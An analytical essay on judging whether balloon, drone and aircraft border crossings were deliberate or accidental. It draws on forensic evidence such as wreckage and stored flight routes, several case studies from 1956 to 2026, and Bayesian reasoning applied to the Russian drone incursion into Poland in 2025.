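The surveillance mission is the best-supported part of the American account. Copp and Baldor (2023) reported in *Chinese spy balloon investigation shifts from a search to a new key phase* that the debris reinforced this claim. StratoCat estimates that the solar panels could supply at least 23 kilowatts, far more than weather instruments need.

The crossing of the mainland, however, was probably unintended. A weather event at the time is enough to explain the turn north, and a planned route past Guam and Hawaii makes sense because the military had sent balloons over both before. In mid-February American analysts were still unsure whether the deviation was deliberate, but The Japan Times reported that senior officials increasingly believed the winds had carried the balloon off course.

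One argument against an accident is the balloon's height. Bogusz (2023), in *The Chinese balloon over the USA*, found it odd that the balloon flew at about 18 kilometres, where people could see it, when such craft usually stay above 30. He thought a fault, a human error or sabotage by Chinese officials who wanted a crisis might explain this. But the superpressure balloons in the Google-linked Loon project flew at 15 to 20 kilometres, so a height of 18 needs no special explanation.

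StratoCat's argument is harder to dismiss. A similar balloon was over Costa Rica at the same time, and China pleaded force majeure for that one too. Two balloons are less likely to stray than one, and the same cold front is unlikely to have carried one to Montana and the other to Central America. However, Costa Rica lies at nearly the same latitude as Guam, so a balloon that passed Guam and kept drifting east could end up there. If that happened, the second balloon followed a foreseeable path, and its crossing was closer to reckless than accidental. It would be little evidence of whether anyone aimed the first one at Montana.

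The first crossing might also have been reckless. The turn came only a few days after launch, and weather services can often forecast a major cold front that far ahead. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese crew saw such a forecast and launched anyway.

### Did it spy on Montana?

American officials contradicted one another about what the operators did once the balloon was astray. In the Post's account, officials said its hovering over nuclear sites in Montana was "no accident", which suggested Beijing had taken advantage of a lucky error. But seven months later, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in CBS News' *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* that the intelligence agencies had high confidence the balloon collected no intelligence. He also said its motor could not overcome the winds at that height. According to CBS News, experts who examined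 the wreckage found that the sensors were never switched on over the continental United States.

The physics supports Milley's account of the hovering. Satterfield mocked the idea that a balloon could hover in a wind of 125 knots, or 64 metres per second, but this overstates the case. The balloon took about three days to cover the 2,900 kilometres from Billings, Montana, to the Carolina coast, an average of 11 metres per second. That is still several times the speed Farley's propellers could manage. A Canadian general likewise told parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca (2023), that the balloon might have had limited steering but mostly followed the wind. If the wind over Montana was light, a drifting balloon would have seemed to linger there. Comparing the balloon's ground speed over the missile fields with the recorded wind at its height would settle the question, but the officials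 who spoke of hovering offered no such comparison.

"No intelligence collection" can also mean either that the operators tried to collect and failed or that they never tried. American officials said they had taken steps to protect the sites, including encrypting communications, so an attempt might have failed. If nobody switched the sensors on, that would mean there was no attempt. Milley told CBS News that the balloon "got no intelligence", which fits both. The finding about the sensors is the stronger claim, but it covers only the continental United States, not Alaska or the Pacific, and it doesn't explain why the sensors were off. The operators may have decided against spying on the mainland, or lost contact with the balloon.

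A lost link would also explain why nobody brought the balloon down over the ocean in the four days between its turn and its arrival over Alaska. In December 1962, an American test balloon did not respond to a command to descend and later drifted across Florida and out over the Atlantic, where Navy jets shot it down because it endangered air traffic. China's failure to warn Washington isn't clear evidence of intent either, because the Post's sources described confusion inside the Chinese government.

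### Project Genetrix

In 1956, the United States also gave a weather-related explanation for balloons that it intended to send across the Soviet Union. Before the launches, the U.S. Department of State secretly told ambassadors about the Air Force's Project Genetrix in its *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. The plan was to launch about 2,700 balloons, 2,500 with cameras and the rest with equipment for intercepting signals. They would drift east over Communist territory for several days, and crews would recover them in the western Pacific. The message also included the cover story that the balloons were gathering weather data for an international scientific programme.

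Launches began on 10 January from bases in Europe and Turkey, and the Soviet Union protested within a month. At a press conference on 7 February, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that it was hard to tell where a balloon would go, according to CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air*. Two days later the State Department promised to avoid launching balloons that "on the basis of known data, might transit the U.S.S.R." If the government could keep that promise, it must have been able to predict the drift fairly well. It had data from more than 500 test balloons that the Air Force had launched by the middle of 1954, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the project.

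Dulles had a point about individual balloons. A CIA history reprinted in *Giebelstadt, West Germany* describes them as at the mercy of the winds. Many drifted too far south and missed the main targets. Of the 516 the Air Force launched, only 34 brought back useful photographs. A Genetrix balloon over the deserts of China was off its planned route, but its crossing was still deliberate because the planners wanted it over Communist territory.

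Soviet officials displayed more than 50 captured balloons in Moscow and said that none carried weather instruments. The Air Force had prepared for such doubts by flying almost identical balloons, under the name White Cloud, that carried only scientific equipment. The 50 recovery aircraft stationed in Japan and Alaska were harder to explain away. Crews waiting downwind are better evidence of a planned crossing than any single balloon's track, because no one would station them there for balloons that weren't meant to cross.

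Both governments used weather research as cover for spying, but only the American planners are known to have aimed their balloons at the other country's mainland. A false statement about a balloon's mission therefore doesn't reliably show whether its owner meant it to cross the border.

### Cigarettes over Vilnius

Smugglers in Belarus also have partners waiting downwind. They hang cheap cigarettes under weather balloons, release them when the wind blows towards Lithuania, and track them by GPS so that the partners can collect the cargo. In October 2025 these balloons repeatedly forced the airport in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, to close, and Lithuania responded by shutting its border with Belarus for about three weeks.

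The balloon flights have continued. On the night of 7 June 2026 Vilnius airport closed again for two and a half hours, affecting six flights and about 900 passengers, according to Vakarų ekspresas' *Dėl kontrabandinių balionų grėsmės naktį uždarytas Vilniaus oro uostas* (2026). LRT's *Smuggling balloons disrupt operations at Vilnius airport, again* (2026) attributed the closure to suspected smuggling. In Lrytas' *Dėl grėsmės virš Vilniaus įvesti oro erdvės ribojimai* (2026), the airport's representatives called it a hybrid attack by Belarus. Charter'97's *Three Weather Balloons From Belarus Were Intercepted In Lithuania* (2026) reported that on 10 and 11 November Lithuanian border guards intercepted three more loads of cigarettes, all with trackers, and detained a 28-year-old Lithuanian who had come to pick up a shipment.

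The smugglers clearly intend their balloons to cross the border. They could close Vilnius airport without intending to, because the city is only about 30 kilometres from the border and a wind of ten metres per second carries a balloon that far in 50 minutes. The dispute is about the Belarusian government, which may have allowed the flights even if it launched none of the balloons.

Whether tolerating the launches amounts to intent depends on whether the government could stop them and why it doesn't. If Belarus could easily stop them and holds back because the closures hurt Lithuania, it is using the smugglers, and "hybrid attack" is a fair description. If it knows about the danger to aircraft and doesn't care, its conduct is closer to recklessness. If its border guards are bribed or outwitted, the state has failed to police its territory but has not chosen the result. The trackers and collectors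 show that the trade is commercial, which is consistent with all three cases.

Belarus alerted Lithuania to approaching flying objects on the night of 10 November, according to Pozirk's *Belarus warned Lithuania of approaching drones, Lithuanian defense minister says* (2026), so it can warn its neighbour when it wants to. This makes silence about balloons harder to excuse, although a small balloon may be harder to spot than a drone, and warning Lithuania about balloons is different from arresting the people who launch them.

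Launch records over many months would be more revealing. Smugglers acting on their own would probably launch balloons whenever the wind and the price of cigarettes were favourable. If launches stopped despite good conditions while Minsk was seeking a concession, and resumed when talks failed, that would be strong evidence that the government controls the traffic.

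## What wreckage and onboard memory can prove

The best evidence of a planned crossing is often inside the drone. Its flight computer usually stores the route loaded before launch, and many flight computers also log the positions they computed on the way. Investigators can read that data only if they have the wreck and the memory survived the crash. Without that data, they can usually establish where a drone came from, but seldom whether anyone meant it to cross.

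### From the crash site to the memory chip

An examination starts with making the site safe. An attack drone may come down with a live warhead, and the quickest way to deal with one is to blow it up, which also destroys evidence. On the morning of 25 April 2026, drone fragments fell in a residential part of Galați, a Romanian city on the Danube. By about 2:20 that afternoon, specialists had taken them to a lake shore and detonated them, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence. If investigators expect a dispute, they photograph and map the pieces before any detonation, and remove the electronics if they can do so safely. They also record everyone who handles each part, since an owner who denies responsibility may say that somebody planted it. They can work out the direction of impact and whether the drone broke up in the air from how the debris is scattered.

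Investigators identify the model from its frame, engine and markings. This shows who built the drone, and a serial number may narrow it down to a factory and a production run. The model doesn't show who launched the drone, because armies buy, copy and capture one another's equipment. If both sides own the same model, its range can help show which side launched it. In *On the deliberate stoking of politico-military tensions in Europe* (2026), Zhdanova, Russia's chief delegate to the arms control talks in Vienna, cites the remains of an S-300 missile found near Briceni in Moldova in December 2022. Russia and Ukraine both use this Soviet design, but Zhdanova argues that the missile could not have reached Briceni from Russian-held territory.

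The payload is the best guide to the mission. A camera suggests reconnaissance, and a warhead suggests an attack. The fuel used limits how far the drone can have come. If it took off with ten litres, has two left and burns a litre every 50 kilometres, it flew about 400 kilometres. An empty tank suggests that the drone ran out of fuel, which counts against a claim that it was shot down.

Examiners turn to the flight computer only after that. It keeps its settings and logs on memory chips or a removable card, which hold data without power and can survive a hard landing. Examiners copy the memory before studying it and compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. They can later use the hash to prove that they analysed the data they copied, but not that nobody tampered with the memory beforehand.

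Finally, investigators compare the stored route, the positions in the log, and the drone's actual positions, which they know from the crash site, radar or photographs.

| Stored route | Positions in the log | Where the drone really was | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the border | On the route | On the route | A planned crossing, or a mistake in the plan |
| Stays on its own side | Off the route, across the border | Across the border | Damage, strong wind or an autopilot that was not following the route |
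| Stays on its own side | On the route | Across the border | Spoofing or inertial drift |

A stored waypoint beyond the border is strong evidence that somebody planned the crossing. The main innocent explanation is a typing error, and the rest of the route usually shows whether that is plausible. An error seems likely if a single point is far out of line with its neighbours, but not if six points in a row lie over air bases and are followed by a leg home.

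### The drone that hit Galați

A month after the April incident, a drone struck Galați again. On the night of 28 May 2026, Russia sent 232 drones and a ballistic missile against Ukraine. At about two in the morning, one drone hit the roof of a ten-storey block of flats and exploded, slightly injuring a mother and her small child. Drone debris had often landed in Romania, but no earlier incident there had injured anyone, according to the Associated Press's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026).

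The Romanian Ministry of National Defence (2026) published its technical findings on 31 May. One fragment carried the partly legible name "ГЕРАНЬ 2", or Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. The drone had a carbon-fibre frame and an air-cooled two-stroke engine with four pistons. The electronics pointed to a Kometa navigation unit, which can use several satellite systems at once. The warhead had detonated on impact with the force of about 30 kilograms of TNT. The parts matched debris from six earlier incidents, which Romania had already attributed to Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Romania’s forensic report confirms the Galați drone was a Russian Geran-2* (2026), laboratory tests also found materials and fuel typical of this series of drones.

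The findings show who made the drone, and together with its track they leave little doubt about who launched it. Radar had detected it at 01:46 over Ukraine, ten kilometres east of the port of Reni, during a Russian attack. But the published findings include no stored waypoints and no cause for the crossing. The explosion and fire may well have destroyed the drone's memory.

Within hours, President Nicușor Dan said that Ukrainian air defences had most likely hit the drone over Reni, after which it turned towards Galați. It was one of 43 flying 20 to 30 kilometres north of the Danube, he said in RBC-Ukraine's *Romania explains strike by Russian drone as result of Ukrainian air defense* (2026). The acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, would not confirm this. European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026) reports that he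 could not say whether the turn was deliberate or caused by a lost connection. He added that another agency might know, and that arguing about the change of course distracted from Russia's responsibility. Dan also held Russia solely responsible.

Dan and Miruță disagreed about how much anyone knew. If Dan was right, a third party's fire caused the crossing, which makes it induced. Miruță left open the possibility that it was deliberate. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, read it that way, as a message from the Kremlin to stop helping Ukraine. Aris (2026), in *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block*, wrote that Romania had to take back an early claim of a deliberate attack, and Zhdanova made the same charge. But on the day of the strike a senior Romanian general, Gheorghe Maxim, told reporters that it was "not an attack from Russia against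 Romania". The impression that Romania had claimed otherwise may have come from Dan's Facebook post that day, which called the strike an "assault" with no ambiguity about who was behind it.

### Russia's denial

Moscow first said there was no evidence. Putin told reporters that nobody could know a drone's origin before it was examined, and hinted that this one might be Ukrainian, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 1 June Russia's ambassador to the UN asked to join the investigation and receive the debris, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia demands access to investigation into its own drone strike in Romania* (2026). The next day Zhdanova called the crash a false-flag operation, staged by Ukraine to look Russian, and gave technical reasons.

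One concerned the warhead. Zhdanova said that a Geran-2 carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, which would have destroyed the roof completely, whereas the pictures showed mainly a fire. The ministry's figure of 30 kilograms only partly answers this, because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. A 30-kilogram charge would produce the same pressure at about 84% of the distance that a 50-kilogram charge would. Where the drone exploded, and whether the whole charge went off, would matter more. The ministry may also have estimated the 30 kilograms from the damage, in which case the figure can't explain the damage. None of this affects the evidence from the markings, the engine or the match with earlier wrecks.

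Zhdanova also argued that a drone hit near Reni would have crashed on the spot instead of flying 19.5 kilometres to the building. That is true of a drone that breaks apart, but one with a damaged control surface and a working engine can fly on, and would cover that distance in six and a half minutes at a typical Geran-2 speed of about 180 kilometres per hour. In the same statement, Zhdanova confirmed that Russian forces were attacking the port of Reni that morning, which supports Romania's account because it puts Russian strikes close to Galați at the right time.

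Zhdanova's complaint about evidence was better founded. She said Romania had destroyed all of it by blowing up the April drone. Some must have survived, since the ministry compared the May wreck with the April one, but the demolition left less for anyone else to check.

More precise times might show whether the drone was damaged, but its speed is too uncertain to tell. The distance from the first radar contact to the building, by way of Reni, is about 30 kilometres, or ten minutes at normal speed. If the drone was detected at 01:46 and hit the building at exactly 02:00, it averaged only about 126 kilometres per hour, which suggests damage or a detour. *Razboiul cognitiv al Rusiei impotriva Romaniei* (2026), by the Romanian think tank New Strategy Center, puts the detection at 01:52. If that refers to the same radar contact, the drone averaged about 220 kilometres per hour and was not slow.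 The impact time is also uncertain, because the ministry gives it only as "approximately 02:00".

The wreckage might also show that the drone was hit. Bullets and missile fragments push the edges of a hole inwards and can leave foreign metal behind, while the drone's own warhead pushes them outwards. Miruță suggested that a ballistic examination of the parts might establish more. A route stored in the drone's memory would be better evidence. If it ended at the port of Reni, a planned strike on Galați would be very unlikely.

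Even without that evidence, the case for recklessness is strong. Romania had recorded drone debris on its territory 47 times since 2022, and Russia still launched explosive drones at a port less than 20 kilometres from a Romanian city. Russian planners must have known that some could end up across the river.

### Korea, where investigators read the memory

The two Koreas have repeatedly accused each other using the kind of evidence that Romania lacked. In March and April 2014, people in South Korea found three small crashed drones with cameras, at Paju north of Seoul, on the border island of Baengnyeong and near Samcheok on the east coast. An interim inquiry blamed North Korea based on circumstantial evidence. About a month later, South Korean and American experts recovered the coordinates stored on the drones, according to The Korea Times' *Three drones were sent from N. Korea*. The coordinates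 showed that all three had taken off in North Korea and were programmed to fly over military sites in the South and return to where they started. One crashed because of engine trouble and the other two because they ran out of fuel.

The photographs made this more convincing because, for two of the drones, the places pictured matched the route in the GPS data. The Paju drone had photographed the presidential office in Seoul, and the Baengnyeong drone had photographed troops on two islands. To forge such a match, someone would have to alter the log and the pictures consistently. The ministry reported no such match for the Samcheok drone, so the case for that drone relied more on the coordinates. The model alone would have misled anyone trying to identify the drones' origin, because the North had apparently based them on Chinese drones bought through Hong Kong. Pyongyang called the charge a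 fabrication, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea says crashed drones were programmed to fly from North Korea*.

In June 2017 another drone was found in the mountains near Inje. South Korea's defence ministry said that its stored coordinates began and ended in Kumgang county, North Korea, and that it had photographed the American THAAD missile-defence battery at Seongju, far to the south.

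In October 2024 the roles were reversed, and North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets. It recovered one that had crashed on 8 October. According to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Releases Drone Records*, the North announced that the flight computer held 238 flight plans and records going back to June 2023. It said every flight had stayed inside South Korea except the last, which began on Baengnyeong, and that the computer had logged a plan to scatter leaflets and their release. South Korea's government said it could not confirm the allegation.

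North Korea had a strong motive to forge such data, but more than a year of flights over South Korea would be much harder to invent than a single flight, because South Korea could check the dates and places against its own records. The long flight history is also better evidence of who owned the drone than the launch point is, since a drone that has flown in South Korea for 16 months is unlikely to have been planted by a foreign state.

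The accusation turned out to be right about the sender. South Korean prosecutors charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering the flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, which he declared that December. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced this to 23 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court found that he had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law. It also reduced the sentences of former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, from 30 years to 23, and former military counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung, from 15 years to ten. In February another court had already sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for declaring martial law.

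From the flight log alone, an investigator in this case would have concluded, correctly, that someone had planned a leaflet drop over Pyongyang. The log would not have shown the purpose of the drop. The court found that a few senior people in Seoul intended it to make North Korea react.

The wreck also mattered to the charge of "benefiting the enemy". Prosecutors argued that the crash had leaked classified information about military operations and equipment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The appeal judges read the offence more narrowly than the lower court, requiring actual damage to the country's military interests.

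### The students' and hobbyists' version

In January 2026 North Korea said it had shot down another drone from the South near Kaesong. It published photographs of the wreck, aerial pictures of Kaesong and a flight path with square patterns over the city, and again blamed the South Korean state. eNCA's *North Korea accuses South of another drone incursion* (2026) reported that Seoul had no record of the flight and that the defence minister said the military did not use that model. Hong Min, a South Korean analyst, argued that the army has drones that transmit live video, so it would hardly send an outdated one with a memory card that somebody has to collect to film factory roofs that satellites can already photograph.

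Hong inferred who sent the drones from what they carried, and the investigation largely supported that inference. Three civilians, including a graduate student named Oh and a drone maker named Jang, had launched drones from Ganghwa island on 27 September, 16 November and 22 November 2025, and on 4 January 2026. The drones launched on the first and last dates crashed in North Korea, while the November ones flew over Kaesong and returned to Paju, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. However, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pyongyang's Mixed Messages to Lee* (2026) says the inquiry found that people linked to South Korean intelligence and the military had acted without the government's authorisation.

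North Korea published much the same kind of evidence in 2024 and 2026. Both times it was right that the drone came from the South and that someone had planned the route, but it was right about a government order only in 2024. A stored route doesn't show whether the flight was a president's order or a student's project.

The civilians went on trial for benefiting the enemy as well as for breaking aviation law. Prosecutors said North Korea had extracted flight paths from an SD card in the wreckage, which exposed weaknesses in the South's air defences. On 16 September 2026 the court acquitted all three of benefiting the enemy, because nobody had proved that the drones carried SD cards. The wreckage was in North Korea, and the material Pyongyang had published was not enough to prove what was on board. The court convicted the three of flying drones heavier than two kilograms without reporting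 them. Oh received eight months and the others six, all suspended for two years, according to The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for five years for Oh and three for the others.

South Korean investigators may have missed an earlier chance to read a flight computer themselves. In November 2025 they looked into a drone flight near Yeoju, south-east of Seoul, and questioned Jang, who said it was a hobby. *I flew it as a hobby* (Seo, 2026) reports that they closed the case without examining the computer, which could have revealed the route. They had identified the owner as a South Korean citizen and saw no sign of espionage, so they treated it as a case of an unregistered drone. Critics say a proper examination might have prevented the later flights.

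### Flight 007 and the recorders in Moscow

On 31 August 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 left Anchorage, Alaska, for Seoul carrying 269 people. It flew over the Soviet Union's Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin Island, where a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing everyone on board. Soviet divers recovered the voice and flight data recorders within about two months, but Moscow kept this secret, and investigators had no access to the recordings for nine years.

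The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, therefore had to carry out its first inquiry without them. It was left with two main explanations, that the autopilot had held a constant heading or that the crew had entered a starting position ten degrees of longitude off. Others suspected that the airliner had been spying, as the Soviet Union claimed.

Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993. The *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* in ICAO's second report describes an aircraft that drifted steadily north of its route for more than five hours. About three minutes after take-off, it turned to a magnetic heading of roughly 245 degrees, which it held until the attack. No system had malfunctioned. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the inertial navigation system too late. The autopilot could join the programmed route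 only from within 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres). Beyond that distance, it kept the old heading even with the switch set to inertial navigation, and the cockpit displays did not make this obvious enough.

In the table's terms, the programmed route was sound but the autopilot wasn't following it. The flight data fit an accident well, because a spy plane would probably have turned towards a target. ICAO also found no evidence that the crew ever knew they were off course. This doesn't prove they didn't know, and voice recorders of the time kept only about the last half hour. But if the pilots had known they were over Soviet territory, they would probably have discussed it during that half hour.

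The recorders also show how much harm a single wrong identification can do. Soviet ground controllers had assumed the intruder was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. The Soviet government, which had made the spying charge, then held the tapes that would have undermined it.

### Logs from an interested party

Governments also publish logs, which raises other problems. In late December 2025 Russia said that Ukraine had sent more than 90 drones to attack Putin's residence near Lake Valdai. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin’s Valdai Residence* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on an unnamed American official, that the CIA had found no such attack and believed the target was a military site elsewhere in the region. Russia then announced that it had recovered one drone's flight plan. Its military intelligence service gave American representatives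 what it described as the decrypted route and the drone's controller, according to The Kyiv Independent's *After Putin claim to Trump, CIA rejects allegation of Ukraine attack*.

A file could be forged, and even a genuine one could mislead. A waypoint near Valdai might be a turning point on the way to the military site, so the destination matters more than whether the route passes the residence. One file is also weak evidence about 90 drones, and a government that holds many wrecks can publish the one log that suits it. Russia's defence ministry showed a map of the drones' paths, but more than half had come down hundreds of kilometres away, near the Ukrainian border, and the ministry did not explain how it knew where they were going.

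Handing over the hardware is more useful than publishing a map, provided that the recipient can examine the original chip and has no stake in the answer. The examiner still has to compare the log with things the sender could not control. The examiner can look up which satellites were in view at a given place and minute, and what the wind was. Wind appears in the log as the difference between the drone's heading and its path over the ground. Shadows in photographs give the time of day. A forger can get all of these right, but it takes a lot of work, and the drone's owner may still have records that contradict the forgery.

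An honest log can also be wrong if someone spoofed the drone, though photographs taken on board may expose the false positions.

Memory is also more likely to survive in drones that carry cameras or leaflets than in those that carry explosives. Several of the Korean drones, which carried cameras or leaflets, came down largely whole, while the Galați drone's warhead exploded. The crossings that investigators can reconstruct best are therefore mostly reconnaissance flights, which are nearly always deliberate. Attack drones that stray in wartime tend to destroy the evidence of where they were going. Anyone who judged all crossings by the wrecks with readable memory would overestimate how many were deliberate.

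## Weighing the evidence for accident and for deliberate action

When a drone's memory burns, or a government keeps its contents secret, outsiders have to judge intent from clues that fit more than one explanation. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which each clue should change an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

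The prior odds compare two explanations before the clue arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the clue is under one explanation than under the other. If *D* is a deliberate crossing, *A* an accidental one, *E* the evidence, and the upright bar means "given", the rule is:

P(*D* | *E*) / P(*A* | *E*) = [P(*D*) / P(*A*)] × [P(*E* | *D*) / P(*E* | *A*)]

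Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a crossing was deliberate rather than accidental at 1 to 4, then finds a clue that is three times as probable after a deliberate crossing as after an accidental one. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The clue supports intent, but an accident is still more likely.

People who argue about crossings often estimate only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. For example, "This is just what a probing attack would look like" is a claim about P(*E* | *D*), and it is weak evidence of intent if an accident would look the same.

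### Poland, 9–10 September 2025

That night Russia launched over 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Sikorski* (2025), and some of the drones flew into Poland. The first crossed the border at about 23:30 and the last at about 6:30. NATO aircraft shot down up to four of them, the first time the alliance's aircraft had engaged enemy targets inside a member country, as Newsday (2025) reported. Nobody died. A missile from an allied fighter took the roof off a house in the village of Wyryki, though a drone at first appeared to have caused the damage.

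The counts vary, partly because they measure different things. Prime Minister Tusk first spoke of 19 violations of Polish airspace. He later put the number of drones at 21, according to *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025). Prosecutors eventually counted more than 30 drones at 27 places in five provinces, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). One was found at Mniszków in central Poland, 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border.

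The prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they could not establish who personally ordered and directed the flights, which is different from finding that nobody did. Their spokesman confirmed the closure and the reason for it, according to *Umorzone śledztwo w sprawie rosyjskich dronów* (Puzio, 2026). Their answer on motive is classified, but Rzeczpospolita's sources say investigators lean towards the view that Russia sent the drones to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

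This evidence is hard to weigh because the detailed analysis was secret, according to Bejda (2026), who replied to parliament for the defence ministry. Many of the drones came down without exploding, so investigators may have read their stored routes, which would be better evidence than anything made public. If a stored route ended in Poland, Poland would have had a strong reason to publish it, and it apparently has not published one. But it may also want to hide what data it can recover from a wreck.

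### The case for intent

Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, at first based his argument on the number of drones. He said one or two might be a malfunction, but with 19 it "defies imagination that it could have been accidental". In the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?*, Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, similarly noted that earlier incursions had involved single drones or very few. According to Sydorenko (2025), Poland's deputy foreign minister, Marcin Bosacki, also cited the duration, telling the UN Security Council that 19 violations over seven hours could not be accidental.

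Sikorski gave two more reasons in a Guardian interview summarised by Polskie Radio (2025). All the drones came from a single launch site, and all were unarmed, whereas he would have expected strays from that night's attack to include a mix of types.

Some of the drones also contained Polish SIM cards. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) treats this as preparation, because Russia had been testing modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards since June. The cards are among the better clues for intent, because a drone could use one to report its position over Poland. But Polish cards also work in Ukraine through roaming, and a foreign card may attract less attention there than a Ukrainian one. It would help to know how many of the drones that stayed over Ukraine that night carried Polish cards, because a similar share would make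 the cards weak evidence that the crossing was deliberate.

*Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that before the attack, social media accounts known for Russian disinformation claimed Ukraine was preparing a provocation on the Belarusian border to drag Poland into the war. The timing suggests foreknowledge, but here too a comparison with ordinary nights is missing. If such accounts make the same claim every few weeks, it would have preceded an accident too. PISM also found that some of Russia's largest disinformation networks stayed inactive, which is slightly surprising if Moscow had planned the raid.

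### The case for accident

The flight pattern of the Russian drones that entered Poland is the most direct evidence for an accident. In *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*, Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand quote a senior Western intelligence official who leaned towards an accident and thought the pattern showed lost drones trying to regain a GPS signal after Ukrainian jamming. Some American officials thought the crossing was intentional, and one put the odds at "50-50".

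Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare expert at RUSI, argued in Newsday that a jammed drone would land or fly back. He thought a drone that switched to inertial navigation could have flown deep into Poland only if Russia had given it a mission there. That claim is too strong, because an autopilot with a false position can hold its course until the fuel runs out, and a drone that overshoots the Ukrainian city of Lviv on a westward course reaches Poland after about 70 kilometres. The drones lying out of fuel across Poland look more like the result of such a navigation error than of a planned survey.

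Belarus also warned Poland that stray drones were coming. Its chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that jamming had sent them off course and that his forces had shot some down. The Western official took the warning as a sign of an accident, because Russia doesn't usually talk about such operations in advance. But the Belarusian officers who gave the warning may not have known Russia's plans. If so, they would have warned Poland whether or not Moscow meant the drones to cross, and the warning isn't evidence of either accident or intent.

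The Spectator's *Why is Putin probing Poland with drones?* (2025) argues that a deliberate raid would have had no sensible purpose. Relations between Poland and Ukraine were worsening, which suited Moscow, and an attack on Poland could only bring the two countries together. The drones flew in different directions instead of concentrating on a target. It also mentions reports that Russian bombers broke off their missions after the drones went astray, which, if true, would suggest that commanders were surprised.

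However, a test of reactions doesn't need a target, and governments do choose foolish operations. Sikorski called the incursion "tactically stupid" while insisting that Russia had planned it. Both claims can be true, but the worse an operation serves its supposed planner, the lower the prior odds that anyone planned it.

Russia's own statements add little. Its defence ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland, which would be true whether the incursion was an accident or a test. According to OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter*, the ministry also said the drones' range did not exceed 700 kilometres. But Mniszków is almost 800 kilometres from the closest point of Russia's Bryansk region, the nearest launch area that Polish investigators identified. Either Russia understated the range or some drones carried extra fuel. Extra fuel would suggest preparation only if the decoys meant for Ukraine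 didn't carry it too.

### Can 19 drones stray by accident?

A large number of crossings is evidence against accident if each drone strays for its own reason. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones and each has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of straying into Poland, independently of the others. On average, two would stray. The probability of 19 or more straying would be about 5 in 10 trillion, so with an attack of this size every night, it would happen about once in six billion years.

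But drones in the same attack don't fail independently. One jammer can affect every drone in range, and operators often program drones in bulk, so 19 or 20 drones that meet the same interference may all respond the same way, as officials told Lillis and colleagues. A single event that makes many systems fail together, like this interference, is called a common cause.

Suppose that on one night in a hundred, strong interference raises each drone's chance of straying from 0.5% to 5%. On such a night 20 drones stray on average, and the probability that 19 or more stray is 62%. Averaged over all nights, that probability is about 0.6%, more than ten billion times what it would be if the drones strayed independently. The first figure was so low almost entirely because it assumed independence.

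Suppose that half of all deliberate raids would involve 19 drones or more. The likelihood ratio is then 50% divided by 0.6%, or about 80. That is strong evidence for intent, but the conclusion also depends on the prior odds.

| Prior odds of a deliberate raid | Posterior odds | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 80 to 200 | 29% |
| 1 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 80% |

The first row is easier to check by counting nights, for example 100 with a deliberate raid and 20,000 with a large attack but no raid. On 50 of the raid nights, 19 or more drones enter Poland. Strong interference occurs on 200 of the other nights, and on about 124 of those, 19 or more drones stray into Poland. So when a Polish officer sees 19 or more drones, the cause is a raid in 50 of 174 cases, or about 29%. If a protest requires a probability above 25% and a strike requires one above 90%, as in the earlier example,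 the probabilities in both rows of the table justify a protest but not a strike.

The 0.5% rate assumed for ordinary nights must be too high. By September 2025, Russia had fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine that year, according to an Associated Press count in Newsday. At 0.5%, nearly 180 of them would have strayed into Poland, far more than anyone reported. Using a lower rate barely changes the result, because almost all of the 0.6% comes from nights with strong interference.

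How often such nights occur matters much more. A senior Ukrainian official told Lillis and colleagues that he had "never witnessed such huge deviations" in over three years of war. If such nights occur once in a thousand instead of once in a hundred, the likelihood ratio rises to about 800, and even prior odds of 1 to 200 give an 80% probability of intent. But Russia launched only about 140 drones a night on average that year, so there had been few attacks on the scale of 9 September in which a mass deviation could have occurred.

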